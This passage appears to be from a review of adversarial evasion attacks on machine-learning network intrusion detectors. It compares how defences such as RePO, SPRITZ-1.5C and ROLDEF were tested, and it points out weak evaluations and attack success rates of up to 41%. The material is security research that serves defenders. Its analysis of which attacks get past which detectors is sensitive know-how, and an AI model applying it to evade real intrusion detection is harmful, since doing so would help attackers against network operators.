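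The claimed improvements of 45% and 12% are percentage-point differences from these earlier detectors. They don't measure how much a denoiser helps an existing classifier, because RePO does all of the intrusion detection itself.

This test is stronger than most because the attacker targeted the defence and edited packets. But the attacker considered one packet at a time and tested changes on a copy of the defence with its own random masks. An attacker who planned over a whole connection and averaged over many masks would probably lower the detection rate. The test also allowed delays of up to 15 seconds between packets, which is generous to the attacker because such delays could ruin a flooding attack.

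SPRITZ-1.5C, the ensemble of two autoencoders and an ordinary network in *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks*, shows how much the target of an attack matters. Its designers first computed eight kinds of attack on the ordinary network alone and sent the results to the full system. They then ran the same attacks directly on the full system. One of the eight, L-BFGS, resembles the Carlini-Wagner attack in searching for the smallest change that succeeds. These are success rates for six of the attacks:

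| Attack | Computed on the ordinary network, N-BaIoT | Computed on the full system, N-BaIoT | Computed on the full system, RIPE-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0% | Failed | Failed |
| BIM | 0% | Failed | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0% | Failed | 10.1% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Below 0.1% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| L-BFGS | 0% | 41.0% | 20.1% |

The abstract highlights the fall in attack success from 99% to zero under an iterative form of FGSM, but L-BFGS fooled the same system 41% of the time. The designers still call the system secure because they count an attack as effective only if it succeeds more than half the time. An intruder who sends five flows, each with an independent 41% chance of fooling the system, has a 93% chance of getting at least one through.

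The true attack success rate is probably higher. DeepFool has no perturbation budget, so a success rate of 0.2% suggests that it found no useful gradient. The same problem could explain why FGSM and BIM failed. A label-only attack would have helped to settle this, but the designers did not run one.

The perturbation budgets are also unclear. FGSM with ε = 0.001 changed at least one value by an average of 39.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is about 155 times what that ε allows. The paper describes 500 attack samples but lists error rates as low as 0.0001, which would require at least 10,000 samples.

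The defence made successful attacks change the input more. On N-BaIoT, the mean L1 distance for the Carlini-Wagner attack rose 40%, from 6.98 on the ordinary network to 9.80 on the full system. MagNet increased the distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack by a similar proportion, measured in the L2 norm.

No study in this group ran FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and the boundary attack together. SPRITZ-1.5C came closest, with the first three.

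### Whether the attacker could send the flows

A validity check starts by sorting the features. Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort common flow statistics as follows:

- *Directly changeable:* the flow's duration, and the packets and bytes that the attacker sends.
- *Dependent:* total packets, total bytes and the packet rates.
- *Fixed:* the packets and bytes that come back, the protocol and the port numbers.

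Suppose an attacker sends 12 packets and receives 8 over 2 seconds. The overall rate is 10 packets a second, with 6 sent and 4 received. Delays that stretch the flow to 2.5 seconds reduce these rates to 8, 4.8 and 3.2. Adding delays therefore changes the duration and all three rates in a fixed relation, whereas an unrestricted FGSM step could raise the sending rate while lowering the overall rate. These groups of linked features are only approximate, since extra packets may also trigger extra replies.

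The attacks on ROLDEF and the agriculture system fail this check. Gungor and colleagues describe no limits on which features could change, even though some of their features come from device logs and alerts, which someone sending packets cannot set at will. Saadouni and colleagues changed the pixels of an image built from 138 records, but their method does not turn the altered image back into traffic. Soltani and colleagues changed only features an attacker could alter, but this does not ensure those features agree with each other.

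Attacks on SPRITZ-1.5C could be even less realistic. On average, the successful Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS examples changed at least one value by more than 80% of its range. A real attacker might not be able to send them, so the 41% success rate may overstate the practical danger, though it still shows that the model is fragile.

### Headline numbers and what they count

D'Angelo, Ficco and Palmieri (2026) report a perfect detection rate in *Inter-layer autoencoder for mitigating evasion attacks against network intrusion detection systems*. Their attacks had to preserve the traffic's function, which makes the result more relevant than one measured with arbitrary changes. The defence also needs no prior knowledge of the attack. But they limit the claim to their threat model, in which the attacks targeted the classifier, and the detection rate means little without a false positive rate.

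*Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms* (Kakani, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on a mobile test network built to the O-RAN standard, which lets operators run small control programs called xApps. A malicious xApp altered performance measurements in real time to mislead another xApp that used machine learning for detection. The Carlini-Wagner attack cut the detection xApp's accuracy from 92% to 16%, and BIM cut it to about 10%.

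The defence raised accuracy to up to 84% under Carlini-Wagner and 93% under BIM. The 93% is slightly higher than the accuracy without any attack, which would be surprising if both figures counted correct labels. The scoring may have counted recognising the manipulation as a success, as well as restoring the right answer. The defence combines anomaly detection over time, several neural networks and gradient-based checks, so the result is only indirect evidence about autoencoders. The inputs were performance measurements, not flows.

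A score can also improve because the hard cases are no longer counted. In one FGSM test by Kumar and colleagues on the CICDDoS2019 dataset, accuracy rose from 1.27% to 84.19% after MANDA filtered the traffic, although the classifier had not changed. If the test contained only adversarial flows, at most about 1.5% of them passed the filter, since the classifier had labelled only 1.27% of the original flows correctly. If it also contained clean flows, these may account for most of the 84.19%.

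### The studies compared

Two of the nine network defences, RePO and SPRITZ-1.5C, were tested against attacks aimed at the defended system. Only RePO was tested against an attack adapted to the defence, while SPRITZ-1.5C was tested against standard attacks on the whole model. The other seven tests used attacks on an unprotected classifier or surrogate, or disguises that followed fixed rules.

Those seven tests still provide some evidence. They show that the undefended classifiers were fragile, with accuracy falling to about 6% in the ROLDEF test and 10% in the O-RAN one. High scores with a defence show that it can stop attacks designed without considering it, at least when they resemble the training attacks. Low scores are more conclusive because, against stronger attackers with the same access and budgets, accuracy would be at most 65.1% for ROLDEF and 48.69% for the agriculture denoiser.

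| System and data | Test attacks | Same attacks in training? | Attack on the full system? | Limits on altered traffic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROLDEF, X-IIoTID | FGSM, RFGSM, PGD, MIM | Yes | No | None described | 65.1% accuracy with every window attacked |
| Mutated traffic (2020), device traffic | Ten fixed rules | Yes | No | Padding and timing rules | 83.7% detection |
| Mutated traffic (2022) | Changes to packet sizes and gaps | – | No | Padding and timing rules | Up to 95% detection on average |
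| RePO, CICIDS2017 | Delaying, splitting and inserting packets | No | Yes | Packet edits | 62.07% detection at 10% false positives |
| SPRITZ-1.5C, N-BaIoT | Eight, including FGSM, BIM and DeepFool | No | Yes, with standard attacks | None described | Up to 41% of attacks succeeded |
| Inter-layer autoencoder, UNSW-NB15 | Function-preserving attacks | No | No | Must preserve function | All adversarial flows detected |
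| Agriculture system, CICIoT2023 | FGM, FGSM, PGD | Yes, for the random forest | No | None described | At least 96.50% accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
| Stacked classifiers, NSL-KDD | FGSM, generative network | Both, with some cross-testing | No | Changeable features only | F1 of 77.24% and 89.22% under attack |
| O-RAN defence, performance measurements | BIM, Carlini-Wagner | – | No | Live changes to measurements | Up to 93% and 84% accuracy |
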